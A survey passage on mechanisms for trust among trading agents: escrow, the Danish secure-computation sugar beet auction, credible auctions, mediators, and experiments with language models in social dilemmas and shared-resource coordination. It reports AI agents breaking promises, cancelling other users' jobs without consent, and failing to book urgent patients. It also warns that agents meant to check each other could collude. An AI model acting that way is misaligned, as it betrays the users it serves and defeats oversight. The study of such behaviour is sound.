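Some designs rely on a person or organisation to vouch for what code can't check. Futoransky, Sarraute and colleagues (2020), in *Fair and Decentralized Exchange of Digital Goods*, use a blockchain to swap data for tokens, but a notary vouches that the data are authentic. Others leave that judgement to human or AI jurors.

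Another approach is to make disagreement expensive. In NashX, which *FileBounty* (2020) describes, each side deposits more Bitcoin than the trade is worth, and a default can destroy both deposits. Nobody has to decide whether the goods were acceptable, but the scheme allows extortion. A seller can threaten to let both deposits be destroyed unless the buyer pays extra, and a buyer with more to lose may give in.

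### Proof of work done by an agent

Several recent proposals would pay AI agents only after they prove that they have done a job. TessPay, which Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, describe, locks the client's money in a smart contract until the working agent supplies a "Proof of Task Execution". The parties specify in advance what evidence this must contain, and TessPay accepts three main kinds:

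- A TLS Notary record shows that a particular website sent particular data, such as an order receipt.
- An attestation from a secure chip shows which program ran on it.
- A group of oracles can examine other evidence and report what they agree on.

This suits a job like ordering a printer, because a receipt from the shop is good evidence that the agent placed the order. The receipt can also record the model and price, which code can compare with what the client asked for. It doesn't show that the printer arrived or works. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) notes that, for much the same reason, FairSwap's guarantee does not extend to physical goods.

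The evidence is much weaker for a market report. A secure chip can prove that a certain language model wrote the report from certain documents, but the model may still have misread them or made up a figure. Goenka and colleagues criticise systems in which the client pays in advance because they expose the client to "hallucinated outputs", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Proof that the model ran does not remove that risk. The oracles could assess the report's quality, but the client would then have to trust their judgment.

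Xu's proposal has the same gap. The contract pays an agent that supplies a cryptographic proof of completion, and reputation scores record, among other things, whether "the output quality" was high. Code may be able to judge the quality of a computation, but someone has to read and score a report, and that person or agent then affects who gets hired next.

TessPay also leaves a good deal of control outside the smart contract. Its main registry of agents is a database off the blockchain, and its own software finds and ranks agents, then chooses which one gets the job. If one company ran these services, it could keep an agent out of the market without touching the money in escrow.

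## The Danish sugar beet auction, where computation replaced the auctioneer

A smart contract can hold money and enforce a result, but somebody still has to match buyers with sellers and set a price. In a January 2008 auction for Danish farmers, three computers did this together, and none of the computers could read a bid. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes the auction as the first large-scale practical use of secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing it to each other.

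### Why nobody could run the auction alone

Several thousand Danish farmers grew sugar beets, and Danisco was the only company in the country that processed them. Farmers delivered their beets under contracts with Danisco. They could sell these contracts to each other but seldom did. When the European Union cut its support for sugar beets, production had to move to the farms where it was most profitable, and the industry needed a national market for the contracts.

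The Danish sugar beet auction was a double auction, in which each bidder says how much they would buy or sell at every possible price. In an example from ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, a farmer offers to buy 100 tons if the price is 700 kroner or less, and 300 tons if it is 400 or less. The auctioneer adds up supply and demand and finds the price where they match, and all trades take place at that price.

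But a bid reveals a farm's productivity and finances, which Danisco could have used when it renegotiated the contracts. Even if Danisco never did this, farmers who feared it would might have bid differently. The growers' association, DKS, couldn't run the auction alone either, because Danisco administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts. Hiring a consultancy to run it would have been expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on who could see the data and who would be responsible for a leak.

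Danisco, DKS and SIMAP, the research project that built the system, therefore acted together as the auctioneer, using three servers for the computation. In a survey after the bidding, 78% of the farmers who responded agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential.

### How the servers added bids they could not read

The system used secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. Adi Shamir's version works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose that at some price farmer A wants 30 tons and farmer B wants 50. A's computer picks a random slope, say 7, and sends each server one point on the line 30 + 7x. B's computer does the same with the line 50 + 12x.

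| | Server 1 (x = 1) | Server 2 (x = 2) | Server 3 (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer A: 30 + 7x | 37 | 44 | 51 |
| Farmer B: 50 + 12x | 62 | 74 | 86 |
| Sum | 99 | 118 | 137 |

Each server adds its two numbers. The sums also lie on a line, so any two servers can work out its value at x = 0. The line rises by 19 from server 1 to server 2, so that value is 99 − 19 = 80, which is the total demand. No server has seen the 30 or the 50. The real system also made the numbers wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock, so that even the size of a share revealed nothing.

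The servers also kept the totals secret. They started at the middle of the price list and ran a longer protocol that showed only whether demand or supply was larger at that price. If demand was larger, they repeated this in the higher half of the remaining prices, and otherwise in the lower half. About 12 comparisons were enough for 4,000 prices. The servers then revealed the final price and how much each farmer would trade at it.

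The 1,229 bidders submitted bids containing about 9 million numbers in total. The computation took about thirty minutes, according to ERCIM News, and the auction transferred about 25,000 tons of production rights.

Any two of the three servers could have read every bid by pooling their data. The design also assumed that all three would follow the protocol, and a server that broke it could have altered the price. Bogetoft and colleagues accepted this risk because none of the three organisations seriously suspected the others of active cheating. Agents that belong to strangers would need protocols that can withstand active cheating, and those take more computation.

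### Auctions that survive a dishonest auctioneer

Economists who design auctions usually assume that the auctioneer follows the rules. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) drops this assumption. In its model, the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and can break any rule, provided that what each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction. The paper calls an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain from such cheating.

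The second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, fails the test. Bidders do best to bid what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. Suppose three agents bid 10, 7 and 5 for an exclusive licence to a dataset. The winner should pay 7, but the auctioneer can claim that the second-highest bid was 9.90 and charge that. The winner can't detect the lie because it can't see the other bids. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot. Comparing bids afterwards helps only if every bidder takes part, because the auctioneer can attribute the false bid to anyone who stays silent.

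Their trilemma is that an auction designed to maximize revenue can have any two of three properties, but not all three:

| Auction | One round of sealed bids | Honest bidding is best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The proof assumes that only the winner pays and that the bidders' valuations are private, independent and identically distributed. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, which the auctioneer can't inflate, but bidders have to guess how far below their valuation they can bid and still win. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer could invent bids to push up the price, but the last real bidder might then quit and leave the item unsold. If the auctioneer has set the best minimum price, that risk outweighs the gain. Software agents can run through many rounds quickly, so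 an ascending auction may suit them, except where a sale must finish in milliseconds, as in some online advertising.

First-price auctions are less safe than they appear in the table. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the revenue-maximizing version stops being credible if only the seller knows its own costs, because the seller can then change the minimum price as bids come in. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) points out that an auctioneer can return later under an alias, and a bidder that offered 7 for a licence worth 10 to it might then agree to pay 9.

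Hiring a neutral auctioneer is difficult. Akbarpour and Li note that auction houses take a percentage of the price, which gives them a reason to work hard but also a reason to inflate the price. Cryptography offers an alternative. All bidders, including any that the auctioneer has invented, submit a sealed bid and a deposit before anyone opens a bid. Bidders who refuse to open their bids lose their deposits. The original design needed a blockchain, but *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) cites later work that can use any public broadcast channel instead.

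### When players can replace a mediator by talking

The Danish farmers relied on three organisations to run the servers. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) ask when players can replace a mediator by exchanging messages with each other. The mediator they study collects private information and sends back a result, whereas some mediators for language models also act on the players' behalf.

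They assume that players are selfish and that up to k of them may collude. A selfish player might withhold its last share so that it alone learns the result. To prevent this, the players exchange shares repeatedly. In each round, the shares contain the real result with probability α and a blank otherwise, and nobody can tell which until the shares are combined. If anyone withholds a share, the others stop for good.

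Suppose it is worth 10 to a player to learn the result alone, 4 if everyone learns it and 0 if nobody does. Withholding a share is worth 10α on average and honesty is worth 4, so players cooperate if α is at most 0.4. At 0.4 the exchange takes 2.5 rounds on average. Cheating was worthwhile in a simple swap because players knew in advance which message would be the last one that mattered, and here nobody knows that. The exchange still isn't perfectly fair, because a player who withholds a share will sometimes learn the result alone, but on average that player does no better than by being honest.

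With n players, the paper's thresholds are:

- If n is more than 3k, the players need neither cryptography nor knowledge of each other's payoffs.
- If n is more than 2k, they need some knowledge of the payoffs, so that they can make lying unprofitable.
- If n is more than k, they also need cryptography and must accept a small chance of error.

In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) also allow for up to t players who may do anything, because they are faulty, malicious or have unknown aims. They prove that below each threshold there are mediators that the players can't replace under the same conditions.

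| Number of players | Minimum if k = 1 and t = 1 | What the players need |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3k + 3t | 7 | Private channels between each pair |
| More than 2k + 3t | 6 | Known payoffs and a way to punish cheats |
| More than 2k + 2t | 5 | A broadcast channel and tolerance for small errors |
| More than k + 3t | 5 | Cryptography and tolerance for small errors |
| More than k + t | 3 | The same, plus a trusted registry of keys |

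These results assume that messages arrive on schedule. When messages can take any length of time to arrive, one theorem in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) requires more than 3k + 4t players, or at least eight when k and t are both 1.

A Sybil attack can undermine these guarantees. If one operator secretly runs 300 of 900 agents, n is no longer more than 3k, and the first guarantee fails. So somebody has to control who joins. A registry of keys could do this, but then the players have to trust the registry instead of the mediator, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge.

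Even a trusted mediator cannot solve some problems. Suppose several agents each hold a 0 or a 1 and want to know whether the total is odd. One of them can report the wrong number to the mediator, so that everyone else gets the wrong answer, and then reverse that answer to get the right one for itself.

### What an honest mediator cannot do

Buyers and sellers also have a reason to lie, because a buyer who admits that something is worth a lot may have to pay more for it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider one seller, one buyer and one object. Each side knows only its own valuation, and the two ranges of possible valuations overlap. They prove that no procedure can do all of these things:

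1. Make honesty the best policy for each side if the other is honest.
2. Ensure that neither side expects to lose by taking part.
3. Run without outside money.
4. Produce a trade whenever the object is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

This covers every form of bargaining, because an honest mediator could ask both sides for their valuations and then bargain for them exactly as they would have themselves.

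One procedure meets every requirement except the third. The buyer pays the seller's stated cost, and the seller receives the buyer's stated value. Neither side's report affects its own price, so neither gains by lying. But if the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the buyer pays 0.4, the seller receives 0.6, and somebody else has to supply the other 0.2. If cost and value are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average subsidy is 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no procedure meeting the other requirements can work with a smaller average subsidy.

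Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. In a simple game that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. With a cost of 0.4 and a value of 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52, the buyer offers about 0.48, and they miss a trade that would have created 0.2 of value.

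To find the average loss, let g be the gap between value and cost. Positive gaps have a probability density of 1 − g, so if every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be:

∫₀¹ g(1 − g) dg = 1/6

If only gaps of at least 1/4 lead to a trade, the integral starts at 1/4 and comes to 9/64, about 16% less.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also consider a broker who controls all trade between the two sides. The broker maximizes its own profit by allowing a trade only if the gap is at least 1/2.

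| Procedure | Smallest gap that leads to a trade | Chance of a trade | Expected gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade | 0 | 50% | 1/6, or 0.167 |
| Best without a subsidy | 1/4 | 28% | 9/64, or 0.141 |
| Profit-maximizing broker | 1/2 | 12.5% | 1/12, or 0.083 |

The broker keeps half of the 1/12 without lying or breaking its own rules, so making an operator provably honest would not prevent this. Marketplace owners who favour their own products can do further harm.

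The theorem doesn't apply if both sides already know that a trade is worthwhile. If everyone knew that a dataset was worth at least 6 to the buyer and cost the seller at most 5, a fixed price of 5.50 would always work. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites several proofs that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so an auction with 1,229 bidders probably lost little efficiency. But this gives traders a reason to gather in one large market, which gives power to whoever controls access to it.

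### What stayed central in Denmark

The three servers replaced only the person who would have read the bids and worked out the price. Danisco still administered the contracts, including the quantity each covered. A single web server received the encrypted bids, so whoever ran it could have left some out but couldn't have read them.

The rules also came from outside the computation. The organisers had to agree in advance what to do if no price made supply and demand exactly equal. On the day, a representative of each organisation started the computation by inserting a USB stick that held secret keys and typing a password. The protocol needed all three servers, so any one of the organisations running them could have stopped the auction by refusing to take part.

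The cryptography also could not enforce the result. A farmer who bought production rights still depended on Danisco, the only processor in the country, to accept the extra beets and pay for them.

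## Language models in social dilemmas: mediators and contracts against reputation

The three servers in Denmark calculated a price from bids the farmers had chosen themselves. A mediator can also make the players' choices for them. *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006) describes a reliable party that asks players for the right to play on their behalf and then follows a rule set in advance. Players can always refuse and act for themselves.

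Two recent sets of experiments gave language models this kind of help. Third parties raised cooperation more than reputation did, but the experiments left out much of what makes a real arbiter costly or dangerous.

### A mediator that cooperates only if both sides delegate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

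Now add a mediator. If both players delegate to it, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperate | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating never gives a player a lower payoff than defecting, and it gives 1 more if the other player also delegates. If both delegate, neither has a reason to leave, so this is a mediated equilibrium. According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that whenever all players are in the same position, some mediator can achieve the best total payoff in such an equilibrium. They were mainly interested in a stricter condition, under which no group of players can gain by leaving together.

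In the dataset trade, the mediator would act much like an escrow service. If both agents delegated to it, it would pay the seller and deliver the file to the buyer. Otherwise, it would withhold whatever it controlled. To complete the trade, it would need control of both the money and the file.

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) warns that a mediator that uses the delegating players to punish the others can leave everyone worse off. It instead proposes a rule under which each player submits an action and says whether the mediator may change it. The mediator changes actions only if this leaves no delegating player worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator would switch two players from defecting to cooperating if both allowed it.

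### What theory predicts for each mechanism

Tewolde and colleagues compare mediation with three other mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember what happened. After each round there is a fixed chance, δ, of another.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners each round and see their records. A simple version shows what the partner did in earlier rounds. A fuller version also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done, and so on back.
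- **Contracts:** players agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

Their theorem covers any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. Mediation and contracts can each support that outcome in equilibrium, as can repetition and the fuller reputation system if δ is high enough. The proofs all rely on a similar threat, that players will return to the worse equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan for the better outcome.

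The experiments on repetition use δ = 0.8. A player who always cooperates with a cooperative partner can expect a total of 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. A player who defects gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 7. Cooperation yields at least as much as defection when δ is at least 0.5.

A contract can work in a single round. Suppose both players agree that anyone who cooperates collects 2 from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still gets 2. If only one cooperates, that player gets 2 and the defector gets 1. Whatever the other player does, a player now gets 1 more by cooperating than by defecting.

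Reputation needs the fuller record because a defection can be a punishment. If agent A defected against agent B last round, A may have cheated an honest partner or punished a known cheat. A record of A's actions alone doesn't show which, so an agent that punishes cheats may look like a cheat itself. Tewolde and colleagues prove only a weaker result for the simple version, in which players might not want to carry out a threatened punishment when it is called for.

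The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms, so only an experiment can show which outcome language models will reach.

### How six models played

The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximize its own points. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three other games:

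- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus $2, and the other earns that same lower price minus $2. Each gains by undercutting the other, until both charge $2.
- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put one unit into a common pool. The pool grows by half and everyone gets an equal share, so a contributor gets back only half of its own unit.
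- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate, but the second player can take 20 by keeping everything. If the first player expects this, it won't invest, and both end up with 4.

For mediation and contracts, each model designed its own mediator or contract and then voted for every proposal it approved of. The models played under the winning proposal, but each could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract. Every combination of models played each game three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

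The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
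| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, almost every model defected almost every time, and only GPT-4o cooperated often. Mediation and contracts had the highest averages, but their lead over repetition came mostly from the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. Repetition nearly matched them in the prisoner's dilemma and did best in the trust game.

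Average scores under mediation also varied widely between models. GPT-4o scored 0.24 and Qwen 0.58, while the other four scored between 0.76 and 0.87. Tewolde and colleagues found that the two weaker models often failed to delegate even when a good mediator had won the vote.

Contracts can move wealth between players as well as make them cooperate. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone contributes. These figures varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that a model can sign a contract that makes it worse off.

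Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users kept switching to models with higher payoffs. All six models started with equal shares of the population, and over 1,000 steps those with higher payoffs gained share. With no mechanism, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative models disappeared. With a mechanism, competition between models strengthened cooperation, and the average payoff rose to 0.99 under repetition and to about 1 under both mediation and contracts. The simulation didn't cover reputation, because partners changed every round and the researchers could not assign payoffs to fixed pairings of models.

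### Why past records helped so little

The models of medieval trade predict that traders will cooperate with partners who have a good record and avoid those with a bad one. The language models did only the second. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

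Bad records also built up quickly. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before anyone had a record, all but the two Gemini models defected at least half the time.

The fuller records produced less cooperation than the simple ones. In extra tests on the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, which should have reduced cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly.

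The judge in the Champagne model told traders only whether a partner had an unpaid judgment, whereas the language models had to interpret a list of past moves themselves. A system with explicit rules about which conduct counts as good or bad might work better, but Tewolde and colleagues didn't test one. If one body applied those rules and published the verdicts, though, it would have much of an arbiter's power.

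### Contracts in code and in plain language

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* looks more closely at how models write and use contracts. In its board game, CT-Bench, two players try to cross a four-by-four grid of red and blue squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Each also gets two green chips, for the start and goal squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing.

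Players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to keep the promise. Without a contract, the six models tested broke about a third of their promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

The players could also negotiate one of several kinds of contract before the game. For a coded contract, a judge model turned the agreement into a structured list of squares and chips. Once both players approved the list, the game moved the chips automatically, and a player that couldn't supply a chip it owed scored zero. For a plain-language contract, the judge reread the whole negotiation at every move and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

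On some boards, neither player could finish without two chips from the other. On these boards, both players finished 79% of the time with coded contracts and 61% with no contract, but only 46% with plain-language contracts.

The judge doesn't seem to be the reason. It made three errors in the 1,155 moves it approved. That count leaves out moves it wrongly refused, but the contracts covered about 2.6 squares a game in both versions. The players needed four chips from each other, so they still had to trade for the rest. They agreed on an average of 1.4 further exchanges a game with coded contracts and 0.7 with plain-language ones. When models refused to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time under plain-language contracts and 74% under coded ones. They apparently thought the plain-language contracts covered more than they did.

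Most models played each board only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. When GPT-4.1 played every board five times, its finishing rate with plain-language contracts changed by 10 percentage points.

Coded contracts helped most when one player was unreliable. In some games, GPT-4.1 moved first against Qwen-3-30B, which rejected GPT-4.1's trade offers and broke every promise it made. On boards where the two players depended on each other, GPT-4.1 averaged 0 points without a contract and 54 with a coded one.

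Enforced bargains can still be unequal. Another type of contract let players promise each other points for reaching the goal. On boards where only one player needed help, GPT-4.1 in the stronger position negotiated a net 12.9 points when it could see the other player's situation, but only 5.1 when it couldn't. Danish farmers had a similar reason to hide their finances from Danisco.

### How far the results support a central arbiter

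These experiments seem to support using a third party, but both assume that it enforces agreements honestly and at no charge. The mediators in *CoopEval* always followed the rule the players had voted for, and the software in both studies carried out contracts for free.

Even a modest fee for mediation or contracts would change the ranking. Before selection, mediation beat repetition by 0.11 and contracts beat it by 0.21, so repetition would do better on average if each player were charged more than 11% of the gain from full cooperation for mediation, or more than 21% for contracts. After selection, the lead over repetition is less than 1%, so almost any fee would eliminate it.

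A dishonest mediator could also take bribes. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma delegated to it, it could secretly defect on behalf of one of them. That player would get 3 instead of 2 and could therefore pay a bribe of up to 1. The players in *CoopEval* chose their mediator by vote, but a company that ran one could write rules to suit itself.

The games also do not test verification, because the software recorded exactly who had cooperated and which chips had changed hands. The low error rate in CT-Bench is weak evidence about AI judges in real disputes, because its judge only had to check squares on a small board against a short conversation.

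Repetition needs no third party, which Tewolde and colleagues count as an advantage. But it works only for agents that expect to meet again, and reputation, which is meant for strangers, did worst. The case for a third party is therefore strongest for one-off deals between strangers and much weaker for agents with a long-term relationship. Even for strangers, the third party doesn't have to be central. Where code can check what each side did, a smart contract could apply a mediator's rule.

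Newer models have replaced those in both studies and may use these mechanisms better. Much of mediation's shortfall came from the two weakest models. It is harder to guess whether better models would also benefit more from reputation, because both versions of Gemini, which did best overall, earned less than average under both reputation systems.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Software agents, unlike people, can show each other exactly how they will decide. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who each submit a program that can read the other player's program before acting. One such program cooperates if the other is identical to it and defects otherwise.

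If both players in the prisoner's dilemma submit this program, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The players cooperate in a single meeting, with no record of past conduct and no mediator choosing for them. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea back to a 1984 paper by McAfee. Tennenholtz also proved the much more general result that, with suitable programs, players can reach any outcome in which each gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down.

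The identical-program rule is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Agents from two different companies would never match.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this with programs that look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. In a simple version, each program cooperates if it finds such a proof and otherwise defects. It can cooperate with a program written quite differently, and it never cooperates with one that defects. But when two of these programs meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows why they still cooperate:

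1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program would find it and therefore cooperate.
2. So the programs' proof system can establish that if "both cooperate" is provable, then it is true.
3. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can establish this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists. If the programs can search through long enough proofs, they find it and cooperate.

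Another approach is for each program to simulate the other and copy what it does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a version that stops by cooperating outright with a small probability, ε. If ε is 0.1, a chain of simulations between two players ends after 10 runs on average. The paper notes that this breaks down with three players, because each run that doesn't stop has to simulate two others. At the same ε, each run starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the number of runs keeps growing.

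Language models can read strategies written as code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. An error rate of 12% is high for an agent about to hand over money, and a dishonest seller could write code meant to mislead. In a separate test, though, models told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

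A larger obstacle is that most agents can't usefully show their code. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, which many companies keep secret, and on instructions from its principal. A buyer's agent that revealed those instructions might also reveal the highest price it would pay. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call full access to each other's programs a strong assumption and study agents that know only part of them. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation.

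They consider that cooperation dangerous because AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work could use it to collude. Similar cooperation between sellers can hurt customers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. No shop then gains customers by cutting its price, so all of them can charge what a monopolist would.

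Both sides also need to know that the program an agent shows is the one it will run. Tennenholtz assumes a shared computer that runs both programs, and accepts that it could be viewed as a mediator. The players have to trust whoever runs this computer, even though it doesn't need to choose for them or judge what they did. Large language models are far too big to run on a blockchain, so a blockchain can't replace the shared computer for them. A secure chip could confirm which program an agent is running, but the players would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

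## One coordinator compared with a separate agent for each user

The players in those games knew what every choice was worth to everyone. Agents that share a budget or a calendar must first work out whose need is greatest. One solution is for a single agent to serve all the users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such a coordinator with teams in which each user has a separate agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. The coordinator did better in all four settings, but in two of them teams caught up without putting any agent in charge.

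### Four researchers and one budget

In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that language models process. In one scenario, four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

| Researcher | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the researcher tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 tests | 72 million | Executives need the results on Monday |
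| Viktor | 10 experiments | 54 million | They are for a paper, and the later ones add less |
| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | Drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | A two-stage build | 90 million | Friday would be fine |

The budget could cover all of Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's. But every job starts automatically, and if they all run at once, the budget runs out about a third of the way through, before any job finishes. To prevent this, somebody has to cancel jobs that a user asked for.

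Coordinators achieved 64% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5. Teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% and 12%, and teams whose agents could not achieved 7% and 2%.

Many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, which is fewer than two agents in a team of sixteen.

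Other agents interfered too much. The GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times a night, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Nights with such interference usually scored higher than other nights in the same scenario, perhaps because it removed less valuable work, though the user who lost the job would still have reason to complain. These counts rely on a language model's judgment of whether the other agent had consented, which the researchers did not check against human judgments.

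Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other it could only advise, though users told their agents to follow its decisions. Teams with either kind of lead beat the leaderless teams at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users. This comparison favors the leads, because they were told to spend the budget where it did the most good, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone.

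### A clinic with no free appointments

In the second setting, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic during the morning. To fit one in, an agent has to move someone's routine appointment to another time. Each caller has a separate agent, so a team has 17 to 52 agents.

In half of the scenarios, the facts that make a case urgent arrive in separate calls. For example, a 77-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to postpone next week's blood test. An hour later, his daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just put her father on an antibiotic. Together, these facts mean he needs the test today.

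The table shows how often urgent patients got an appointment in time and any patient they displaced got a new one.

| Model | Coordinator, facts in one call | Team, facts in one call | Coordinator, facts scattered | Team, facts scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
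| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Missing information explains only part of the gap. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose facts were scattered, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the morning. The agents often booked a later day rather than move a routine patient. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time when their agents had only the shared patient notes and calendar, compared with 69.5% when the agents could also message each other.

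The most effective remedy was a set of three instructions for every agent:

1. Do not offer an urgent patient a waiting list, advice or a later date in place of an appointment today.
2. Act on what you hear about a patient, even if it comes from another caller.
3. Book the appointment before ending the call.

With these instructions and still no agent in charge, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams, above the coordinator's 84.3%, and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams, above the coordinator's 74.2%. The coordinator did not receive the new instructions, so the result shows that good procedures can make up for the lack of a coordinator, not that teams would do better than the coordinator if both had them. The coordinator's original lead may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers had screened the scenarios to make sure that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed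 about 80% of the time.

### Leaders, priorities and automatic checks

In the third setting, four users each want a change to a program included in the next release. Every change must pass automated tests, but there isn't enough time to test all four. In the hardest of the three scenarios, the changes need 130 minutes on the only test machine and the deadline is 105 minutes away. Across all three, teams delivered 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for coordinators.

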